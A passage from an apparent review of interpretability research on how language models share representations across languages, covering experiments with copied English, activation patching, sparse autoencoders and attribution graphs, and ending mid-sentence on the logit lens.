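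Reversing every sentence of the copy is a cleaner manipulation because it preserves the vocabulary and the statistics of neighbouring words. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, did this with very small BERT models trained on an easy-to-read New Testament of 17,000 sentences, with five runs per condition. Their multilinguality score averages how often the nearest match for an English word or sentence is its exact counterpart in the copy, at the input and at layer 8. Reversal lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.01, although the models predicted hidden words almost as well as before. In a larger experiment with real Wikipedia text, reversing German lowered XNLI accuracy in German after training on English from 57% to 41%, while accuracy in Hindi stayed about the same.

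Dufter and Schütze suspect that the cause is the way BERT encodes word order, by adding a position vector to each token's own vector. The first word of a reversed sentence corresponds to the last word of the original, and the position of that last word changes with the length of the sentence. Two copies in normal order can use the position vectors as a common reference. When the copy had its own position vectors, the score fell to 0.30.

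Two other links mattered little individually. Giving each language its own special tokens, such as the marker for a hidden word, lowered the score to 0.66. BERT training also replaces some hidden words with random tokens, which can come from either language, and the score was 0.68 without these replacements. Removing all three links together lowered it to 0.12. The finding that vocabulary overlap hardly matters therefore applies to models that still have other connections between the languages, and it doesn't show that identical grammar is sufficient by itself.

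The content of the text also mattered. The copies in these experiments contained the same verses. When Dufter and Schütze instead gave each language a different half of the corpus, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. Those models also had half as much distinct text and fitted it less well, even after twice as many passes.

### Which layers have to be common

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave each language in a pair its own token vectors and lower layers, and varied how many upper layers the two languages shared. Transfer fell as they shared fewer layers, most of all between distant languages. It fell to chance when the token vectors and the bottom six layers were separate. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports the same experiment and adds that transfer remained reasonably strong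 when only the bottom three layers were separate.

The pattern fits the earlier picture of language-specific early layers around a multilingual middle, but it adds a constraint. Two separate stacks of six layers apparently produce unrelated representations, which the shared upper layers don't reconcile. The extra parameters in the separate layers didn't improve transfer. The method may exaggerate the decline, because Conneau, Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers during the English task training, so models with fewer shared layers also had fewer layers with which to learn the task.

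### Copies that stay separate

Models that predict the next token seem much less inclined to merge two copies of English. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, on English books. They assigned each passage at random to one copy of English, so the copies had no passages in common. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and derived a token efficiency from it:

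efficiency = tokens a monolingual model needs for the same perplexity ÷ tokens the mixed model saw in that language

A value above 1 means that text in the other copies helped. All the mixed models below processed 1.2 billion tokens in total.

| Training text | Perplexity, first copy | Perplexity, second copy | Efficiency, second copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One language, 1.2 billion tokens | 21.9 | – | – |
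| One language, 0.6 billion tokens | 25.3 | – | – |
| One language, 0.12 billion tokens | 48.4 | – | – |
| Two copies, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, the first at 50% | 24.6 | 33.4 | 3.56 |

With an even split, the model did slightly worse on each copy than a monolingual model that had seen only that half of the text. The vectors for matching tokens were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the model did about as well on the rarer copy as if that copy had twice as much text, and the average similarity between matching tokens' vectors rose to 0.28. The cosine similarity between gradients from equivalent passages also rose, from 0.07 to 0.53, so training on one copy helped the other more.

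A dominant language increases sharing between copies. Schäfer and colleagues found this even when they changed only the order of the training text. They started with a 90/10 split and switched to 10/90 halfway through, so each copy still supplied half of the text. After 3.6 billion tokens, the perplexities were 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both copies under a constant even split. A plausible explanation is that the model develops a separate system early on for each of two equally common languages, but can reuse an existing system for a rare language.

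The effect didn't carry over well to English and French. When French made up 10% of the text, its efficiency was 1.05 with separate vocabularies and 1.27 when the two languages used the same tokens for identical word pieces. But the internal states for a sentence and its translation were no more alike than under an even split, gradient similarity hardly changed, and with longer training the efficiency fell below 1. The switching schedule made the models worse at both languages. These results give no good evidence that dominance causes sharing between real languages, although they come from small models and only one language pair.

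Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, asked whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted texts about each fact into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, in all 16 combinations. They then fitted a line to the model's accuracy on questions in language A:

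accuracy in A = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The transfer score is 100·β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. If an exposure in English raises accuracy on Arabic questions a tenth as much as an exposure in Arabic does, the score in that direction is 10%.

English and Arabic scored 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters. Two copies of English scored −2.6%, and −0.1% when their training text was identical apart from the inserted facts. (Small negative values are noise.) The model had in effect learned English twice. The token vectors for the two copies had a similar overall shape, and a linear map could largely align them, but matching tokens had different vectors.

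Gaber and colleagues then forced part of each pair of matching vectors to be identical. Tying 20% of the dimensions gave a score of 8.6%, and tying 50% gave 82.7%. When the matching vectors started out identical but could change freely during training, the score was 78.6%. Gaber and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training pulls aligned tokens apart. It also suggests that most of the benefit survives without any constraint, so the starting point may largely determine whether the copies end up merged or separate.

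For natural languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, while keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same treatment raised Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. With a scrambled dictionary, Arabic scored only 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%. Shared tokens seem to help only if they have similar meanings in both languages, which could explain why a shared script was useful mainly between relatives such as Spanish and Catalan in the ATLAS experiments. Separate vocabularies are enough to keep two copies of English apart, but they can't fully explain why English and Arabic stay apart, because most of the gap remained even with matched tokens.

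These results are hard to reconcile with the BERT experiments, in which Fake-English transferred almost perfectly to English. Recalling a particular fact is a stricter test than XNLI, which only needs the states of the two languages to be roughly aligned. But in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments with balanced copies, the model also did badly when it was trained on language-understanding tasks in one copy and tested in the other. The two groups of experiments also differ in the direction of prediction, the random replacement of words in BERT training, and the number of passes over the text, and none of the studies isolates which of these differences matters.

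### Sharing over the course of training

Researchers can see when sharing develops by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed BLOOM-560M from step 1,000 to step 400,000, and also checked the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and a small model of their own. Early on, a probe could identify the language of a text from any layer. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 57% at the first layer. Accuracy also dipped in the middle layers and recovered near the output.

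They also looked for neurons that respond to specific concepts. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", they collected sentences with and without the concept, machine-translated them, and ranked every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation separated the two sets. Late in training, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept were the same in any two languages. Two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 98,000 neurons would have two or three in common. Chance is an easy baseline to beat, since some neurons respond to whole topics, but the overlap also grew during training and was greatest in layers 10 to 17.

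Riemenschneider and Frank found more direct evidence by intervening on neurons. They used Spanish text to identify the top 500 neurons for a concept, set those neurons to their typical values, and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. At training step 10,000, the model mostly wrote Spanish text related to the concept. At step 400,000, the text was still related to the concept but was mostly in English. The neurons no longer determined the language, and the model presumably defaulted to its most common one. When the neurons were identified from Swahili text, the model never wrote in Swahili.

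*Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2022) is an earlier study of checkpoints from a replica of XLM-R. The lowest layers, 0 to 4, often transferred much worse between languages than the others throughout training. But the layers that supported transfer moved lower over time, by about one layer on average for both sentence inference and grammatical relations.

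Sharing also developed late in Dufter and Schütze's tiny Bible models, mostly after their predictions had nearly stopped improving. Languages thus merge gradually in both kinds of model. This isn't inevitable, however, since the token efficiency of the balanced copies of English fell from 0.89 to 0.64 when Schäfer and colleagues tripled the training.

### Effects of a second language on English

If languages use common components, training on another language should also change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some were trained only on English, while the others alternated between English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Dutch.

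Two networks trained separately have unrelated coordinate systems, so the comparison needs an alignment first. Mukherjee and colleagues found the rotation that best matched the states of 3,000 common English words across two models. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. For one contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is

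D = average over concepts of |position in A − position in B|.

English-only models that differ only in their random starting values also disagree, so the effect of the second language is the disagreement beyond that level. One set of comparisons gave each model 1,500 training steps of English, so the bilingual model trained for twice as long in total. The other gave each model 3,000 steps in total, so the bilingual model had half as much English. Both sets included runs with the same English documents and runs with different ones.

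| What the comparison matches | English documents | Average D between English-only models | Median excess with a second language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons, and on average it was largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing. Influence therefore runs from the second language to English as well as from English to other languages. Chinese text can rearrange English states only by changing weights that English text also uses.

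The effect is small, however, at 7% to 17% of the ordinary disagreement between two English-only models. Each bilingual condition had only one run, and some intervals for individual languages are wide. Plain physical words, such as names of body parts, shifted at least as much as the cultural concepts, so the result is not evidence that a model absorbs a culture's associations. A control with a copy of English as the second language would have separated the effect of another language from that of extra training on different tokens. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether the differences change what the models write.

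### The case for and against scarce capacity

Several of these studies suggest that networks share across languages because they lack room for separate systems. Conneau, Wu and colleagues propose that aligning similar representations saves capacity, and Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the results from their checkpoints as compression. Neither study varied capacity while keeping the rest of the training the same. The experiments that compared model sizes give mixed results.

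| Experiment | Change in size | What else changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dufter and Schütze, copies of English | 12 times the width | Learning rate, number of attention heads | Multilinguality score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 |
| The same, with separate position vectors | 12 times the width | Learning rate, number of attention heads | Score fell from 0.30 to 0.01 |
| K and colleagues, Fake-English and Russian | 4 million to 283 million parameters, by width | Nothing by design | Accuracy gap between the languages narrowed from 18.9 to 14.2 points |
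| Schäfer and colleagues, copies at 90/10 | 11 million to 303 million parameters | Depth | The smallest and largest models both gained more than the middle one |
| Gaber and colleagues, copies of English | 360 million to 7 billion parameters | Architecture, amount of text | Transfer score went from −2.6% to −1.5% |
| Gaber and colleagues, English and Arabic | 360 million to 7 billion parameters | Architecture, amount of text | Transfer score rose from 0.9% to 5.9% |

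The Bible models are the best evidence that limited capacity leads to sharing. A large model with spare parameters and no common position vectors fitted both copies of the text but hardly aligned them. However, the large model also had a lower learning rate, which could have slowed the alignment. When it kept common position vectors, most of the sharing appeared only once it began to overfit, so extra capacity may delay sharing more than it prevents it.

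Only K and colleagues come close to varying capacity alone, since they changed the width of the layers while keeping depth and the number of attention heads fixed. If limited capacity forced sharing, the gap between Fake-English and Russian should have widened as the models grew. Instead, it went from 15.0 points with 12 million parameters to 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million. Differences of that size mean little, because changing only the number of attention heads moved the gap between 12.2 and 15.5 points without any pattern. Depth had a clearer effect. At a constant size of about 136 million parameters, going from 1 layer to 24 reduced the gap from 21.6 to 11.3 points. Even the largest of these models may not have had enough capacity to store two whole languages separately, which limits what the test can show.

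Adding languages to a model of fixed size also makes capacity scarce. Ten equal copies of English had an efficiency of about 1.7, compared with 0.89 for two, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity led the model to reuse its circuits. The result would also fit the argument that more varied tasks favour a general procedure. But each of the ten copies had only 120 million tokens, compared with 600 million for each of the two, and a language with little text has more to gain from any help. The rarer copy in the 90/10 mixture also had 120 million tokens, and its efficiency was even higher, at 2.08, although it shared the model with only one other copy.

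The model trained on an even split of the two copies is hard to reconcile with the claim that limited capacity forces sharing. It did worse on each copy than a monolingual model trained on the same text, which suggests that the copies were competing for capacity. Using a single system for both would have lowered perplexity from 26.1 to about 21.9, but training produced two separate systems. Gradient descent makes small local improvements, and the first steps towards merging two working systems may make predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compactness depends on training tending to find the smaller solution. Here it did not, even though the two tasks differed only in their tokens.

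## Shared representations of meaning

To use a single procedure for all languages, a model would need concept representations, which are internal states that encode a meaning regardless of which word expresses it. "Book", "Buch" and "livre" would all lead to the same state. The copies of English that stayed separate show that training doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to look for such states in models trained on real languages.

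### Similar vectors and usable ones

Researchers first looked for shared representations in encoder models such as multilingual BERT, which produce a vector for every token of a text instead of continuing the text. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) credit studies of these models with finding that they develop language-neutral representations, citing, among others, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette's work on multilingual BERT (2019) and *On the Language Neutrality of Pretrained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020). These studies used probes and measures of similarity between vectors, and Dumas and colleagues point out that neither method is causal.

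A common similarity measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), illustrates the problem. Researchers put a model's states for a set of English texts into the rows of a matrix X and its states for the translations into the rows of Y. They subtract each column's average and compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if the texts have the same arrangement relative to one another in both languages, and it doesn't change if one whole set of states rotates. Suppose a model encodes singular and plural as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in English, and as (0, 1) and (0, −1) in Spanish. CKA is then exactly 1, yet an attention head that reads the first coordinate would get no information from the Spanish states.

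### Patching one translation prompt into another

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept independently of its language. Each prompt gave five word translations as examples, then a new word to translate, and ended with the quotation mark that opens the answer. A source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", while the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the residual stream at the source prompt's last token, after a given layer, to the same layer at the target prompt's last token, then ran the remaining layers.

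They then measured the probability of each concept in each language. Many words have several correct translations ("shop" can be "magasin" or "boutique" in French), so they took all the translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of the translations' first tokens. The most likely answer across 200 pairs of prompts depended on the layer at which they patched.

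| Layer of the patch | Likeliest answer | Content of the copied state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither the output language nor the concept |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| About 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The patched model's answer, "lemon" in Italian, is wrong for both prompts. By layer 12, the source run had determined that the answer should be in Italian, but the concept had not yet reached the last position. After the patch, the later layers retrieved the concept from the French word, which the patch had not changed. In this task, the model therefore determines the output language before it retrieves the concept, and the language can change while the concept stays the same.

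Before layer 12, the state at the quotation mark seems to indicate little more than where the answer goes. Dumas and colleagues also took states from prompts that had the same format but paired random words in random languages, leaving no task to infer. Copying these states into the target run at layers 0 to 11 did not hurt the model's performance.

The two steps don't always happen in that order. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the middle phase was weaker, which suggests that the steps overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, in which the order was reversed.

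### Averaging a concept over languages

These results are compatible with two accounts. In one, concept and language are independent parts of the state. The state for "Buch", for example, could be the sum of a concept vector and a German vector that lie in separate subspaces. The model would then need one output procedure for each language. In the other account, every concept state is tied to a language, and the model needs a separate component for each ordered pair of languages, such as one that turns German states into Italian words. For ten languages, it would need 90 such components instead of ten output procedures.

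To distinguish between the accounts, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They overwrote the state there from a chosen layer onwards, because the concept builds up at that position over several layers. When they patched in a state from the German word for "book", the model answered with the Chinese word for "book" as long as the patch began by layer 15. Both accounts predict this result, since a German-to-Chinese component could also produce it.

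The decisive test replaced the single state with an average. The five source prompts contained the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, with five different output languages. If concept and language are independent, then

average state = z_C + (z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5) / 5,

where z_C is the concept vector and z_1 to z_5 are the language vectors. The concept vector survives intact. If every state is tied to its language, the average is a mixture that none of the pair-specific components should handle well, and the probability of the right answer should fall.

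Averaging a concept's representations across languages improved the model's translations. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair did not, so the gain came from combining languages and not just from evening out differences between prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which four languages can make up for a word that the model represents badly in the fifth. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual.

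A model with separate German-to-Chinese, Dutch-to-Chinese and Spanish-to-Chinese components might also pass this test, because the average could weakly activate all of them and they would all favour the same Chinese word. Chinese was also one of the averaged input languages as well as the output language, so part of the gain could come from including a representation of the correct Chinese word in the average.

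In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues addressed the overlap between input and output languages. They gave the model a list of words with definitions and replaced the state at the final word with an average from translation prompts. For definitions in English, these prompts contained no English. The model still described the concept about as well as when it was given the word directly, or slightly better, judging by similarity to BabelNet's definitions. This makes the independent account more likely, at least for concepts like those tested, which came from a list of 200 easily pictured things. They did not test words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

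### Breaking states into features

Patching a whole state shows that it contains usable information, but not which part of the state the languages share. Looking at individual neurons often doesn't help, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to decompose the states into features.

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a state x, computes a score for each of several thousand features, keeps only the K highest scores, and tries to rebuild x from them:

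f = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

- Each row of W_enc is the pattern that one feature looks for.
- TopK sets all but the K highest scores to zero, and ReLU removes any that are negative.
- Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt state x̂.

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only K features can be active at once, it favours directions that each capture some recurring property of the text. (Other versions use a penalty on active features instead of a fixed K.)

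A sparse autoencoder describes a state, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder instead imitates a feed-forward block. It reads the block's input and predicts the block's output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones:

predicted output of block m = b_m + sum over layers ℓ ≤ m of W_dec(ℓ→m)·z_ℓ,

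where z_ℓ is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ. One feature can thus stand in for a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes circuits much easier to follow.

An attribution graph traces how features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, add error terms for whatever it fails to predict, and freeze the attention patterns and nonlinear steps at their original values. This makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear. To calculate the direct effect of feature A on feature B, they pass A's output vectors through the frozen network, take their dot products with the pattern that activates B, and add up the results. Then they discard the weakest features and connections and usually group similar features by hand.

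The graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers need to test its findings by intervening in the original. The graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes, not as a representative sample.

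### The opposite of "small" in three languages

One of those cases concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on it. They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and compared the three attribution graphs.

The graphs had much the same structure. Some features responded to the idea of smallness and others to the request for an opposite, and together they activated features that promote words for "large". The languages largely shared these three groups of features, but not the features that tracked the language of the prompt or those that promoted the word in a particular language, such as "big" in Chinese. Language tracking relied partly on features for an opening quotation mark in English, French or Chinese text.

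Lindsey and colleagues classed 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three simplified graphs. Only the influential features count as shared circuitry in the strict sense, so 20 of 27 overstates how much circuitry the three languages share.

They confirmed the role of each group by swapping features in the original model.

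| Features replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for an opposite | Request for a synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" |
| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt with "hot" | The opposite of "hot" |
| Language of the prompt | Features for another language | The same answer in the other language |

The first two swaps are strong evidence of a shared signal, because features from English prompts produced correct French and Chinese answers. However, the synonym features only worked at unnatural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times normal in all three languages. It would be surprising if a shared representation normally operated at that strength, so the swap is better evidence that the components can respond to the signal than of how strongly they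 usually depend on it. The step from "opposite" to "large" also seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs leave out.

To see whether sharing extends beyond simple questions, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they compared the sets of features active anywhere in the text:

overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in at least one.

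If two texts each activate 300 features and have 200 in common, they share 200 of 400 distinct features, an overlap of 50%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was again highest in the middle layers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice that of the smaller model. This is evidence against the idea that models share features mainly because they have limited capacity. But two models are a small sample, and the larger one may also have had different training data or a better-fitting transcoder.

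Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic's interpretability team, found that the overlap rises as paragraphs get longer. They considered two explanations. Longer texts could accumulate features unrelated to meaning, such as accidental activations, or the model could build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads.

To decide between these, they compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraph. The last sentences usually had more overlap than the first ones. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences had more overlap. Accidental activations should have affected first and last sentences about equally, so both results favour the second explanation. They also mean that the percentage of shared features depends on text length as well as the model, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable unless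 the lengths match.

### Models trained on different mixtures

Lindsey and colleagues could not change how Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes smaller models trained from scratch for the study on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. One set of models had 12 layers and was trained on web text, while another had four layers and was trained on simple stories translated into all five languages.

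The transcoders were trained on equal numbers of states from each language, even when the model was trained mostly on English. A transcoder trained mainly on English would have many detailed features for English and few for Arabic, and this difference would look like a property of the model. The tokenizer was also trained on text balanced across languages.

For each feature, the study counted the text samples in each language that activated it. If p_l is the fraction of those samples that are in language l, the multilingual score is the normalised entropy

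H = −(sum over languages of p_l · log p_l) / log 5.

A feature that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, one that responds to a single language scores 0, and one that responds equally to two languages scores about 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers scored highest with every mixture, as they did in Llama 3.2 1B. The four-layer models had similar scores in all layers. The study suggests that a model needs a minimum size for distinct stages to appear, but the four-layer models were also trained on much simpler text.

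As the share of English in the training mixture grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%, so a dominant language can change the shared features. Alignment could also begin before the middle layers. When equivalent words were each a single token, the first layer sometimes linked them across languages.

The output language depended mostly on a few features in the last layers. Each was active on between half and nearly all of the tokens in its language. They were inactive mainly at the beginning of a text, where English, French and German can be hard to tell apart. These features could be read almost directly from early features and token vectors, so the model apparently carries the language's identity alongside the shared computation and uses it in the last layers.

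Setting one language's late features to zero and adding another's made the corresponding word in the second language much more likely. Making that word the top prediction usually took further changes or a search for the right strength. This control is weaker than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues changed the language with features in the first few layers. The smaller models had such early features after quotation marks, but not consistently in other contexts. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be partly specific to prompts that end in an opening quotation mark.

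If all languages share the middle layers, something else must explain why the model performs worse in Arabic than in English. To investigate, the study continued training a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and updated the transcoder to match. Features in the last layers changed most, and many came to promote words of the target language more strongly. Arabic also had a problem at the input, because even the balanced tokenizer often split its words into small fragments, which the first layers, up to layer 3, reassembled. Both findings fit the explanation that the shared middle layers work but are weakly connected to some languages. However, late layers might change most in any further training, so the location of the changes is only modest evidence for this explanation.

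### Recurring features with different effects

Features that are active in many languages don't necessarily do the same work in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this with features for starting a translation. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had identified such features in Gemma 2, using English instructions and English source texts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search with four combinations of languages:

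- English to Chinese, with instructions in English
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English

They selected sparse autoencoder features that were often and strongly active at the relevant positions in the prompt. They also required that switching a feature off always change the model's state in nearly the same direction. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 features met these conditions in all four combinations. By coincidence, 22 also did in Gemma 3 4B.

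Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero on 862 other texts, and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that reaches 100 for a perfect translation. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. They concluded that only one feature in each model clearly did this. The table gives the range of effects over the four combinations for those two features and three of the others.

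| Model and feature | Change in score when doubled | Change in score when set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, layer 10, feature 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, feature 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, feature 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, feature 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, feature 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

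The two features that passed also worked well outside the four original combinations. Across 23 settings, which added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, doubling the Gemma 2 feature always improved translations and removing it always made them worse. The Gemma 3 feature did the same in 22 of the 23. The features affect whether the model translates at all. When Gemma 2 had to translate from English into Chinese, about 36% of its outputs were something other than a translation, such as a summary or advice. Doubling the feature reduced this share to 22%, and removing the feature raised it to 53%. Doubling the feature did not consistently help in tests on summarizing and on finding names.

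Feature 348 in Gemma 2 supports the warning in the paper's title. It was active in all four language combinations, but removing it improved translations from Chinese into English by almost 3 points and made those in the other three combinations at least 8 points worse.

However, the conclusion that only one feature transfers is too strong for Gemma 3. Six of the other 21 features also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four combinations, though by less. Feature 273 failed the test because doubling it lowered the score, but it is clearly important for translation, since removing it lowered the score by more than 10 points in all four combinations. Nguyen and colleagues also changed only one feature at a time, and they note that the others might matter together.

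### Swapping features during mathematical reasoning

A stricter test of sharing is whether one language's feature values can replace another's while a model reasons. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) ran this test on five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models solved grade-school mathematics problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, leaving 60 to 202 of the original 250.

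They trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 active features at each selected layer. They then took a German and an English solution to the same problem, found the features active in both, replaced their English values with the German ones, and rebuilt the English state. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the original state, so that only the swapped values differed. The model then ran its remaining layers on the altered state.

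To measure the disruption, they compared the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning before and after the swap. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Since swapping more features naturally does more damage, they divided by the number of features:

disruption per feature = (average KL between languages − average KL within a language) / average number of shared features.

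They also trained a second autoencoder with an extra objective that makes feature activations more similar for states from the same problem, regardless of language. If similar activations were interchangeable, swaps should have become less disruptive wherever the objective increased similarity.

| Model | Active features shared by two languages, standard autoencoder | Average increase in CKA from the extra objective | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
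| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity rose almost everywhere, but swaps became consistently less disruptive only in the two Qwen models. Llama had the largest increase in similarity, but swaps became less disruptive in fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, swaps became more disruptive in every layer.

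Gemma also shows most clearly that raw overlap can mislead. Two languages shared about nine tenths of their active features, yet swapping the shared features' values between the languages changed the model's top prediction in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. In a check at one layer, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language. Most of Gemma's shared features were apparently active whatever the problem, so the overlap is weak evidence that its languages share a representation of the problem. In most of the other checks, values from a different problem were more disruptive, as expected if the shared features carried information about the problem.

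The percentages for Llama and Phi need similar caution. Bogdanov and Huang attribute the results in Llama's middle layers to largely separate pathways for different languages. But in Phi, the standard autoencoder found that at most 17% of active features were shared, while the second found up to 39%, so the measured amount of sharing depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the model's states. An autoencoder can represent one shared direction with several features that each respond to a different language. The two models with the least overlap also supplied the least data for training the autoencoders.

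The most consistently shared features responded to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, the verb that introduces an answer, or the beginning of a new step, and didn't represent arithmetic. The experiment is therefore more informative about how models organize a written solution than about how they calculate. It also has no good measure of ordinary variation between solutions, because each problem had only one solution per language and the comparison within a language could only pair that solution with itself. Two English solutions with different wording might also disrupt each other, so some of the disruption between languages may have nothing to do with language.

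These findings are compatible with the successful patches in Dumas and colleagues' experiments. A model can correctly name a book in Chinese if the copied state identifies the right concept, even if many other probabilities change. Bogdanov and Huang counted every change in the probabilities as disruption, and they took states from texts that could differ in wording and step order. A state can therefore carry a concept from one language to another without being a full substitute for the state it replaces.

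## Whether models pass through English

Internal states that work in several languages may still be closer to one language than to the others. The English pivot hypothesis is that the common form in the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English is English-like, and that the model converts every other language into it and back. People often put it more strongly. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a news report claiming that a machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian only at the last moment. The hypothesis concerns hidden states, so it is separate from the question of why some AI agents openly translate a task into English before working on it, as in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026).

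### Reading a middle layer early

Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. But the residual stream has the same width in every layer, so a researcher can apply that step to a middle layer as well:

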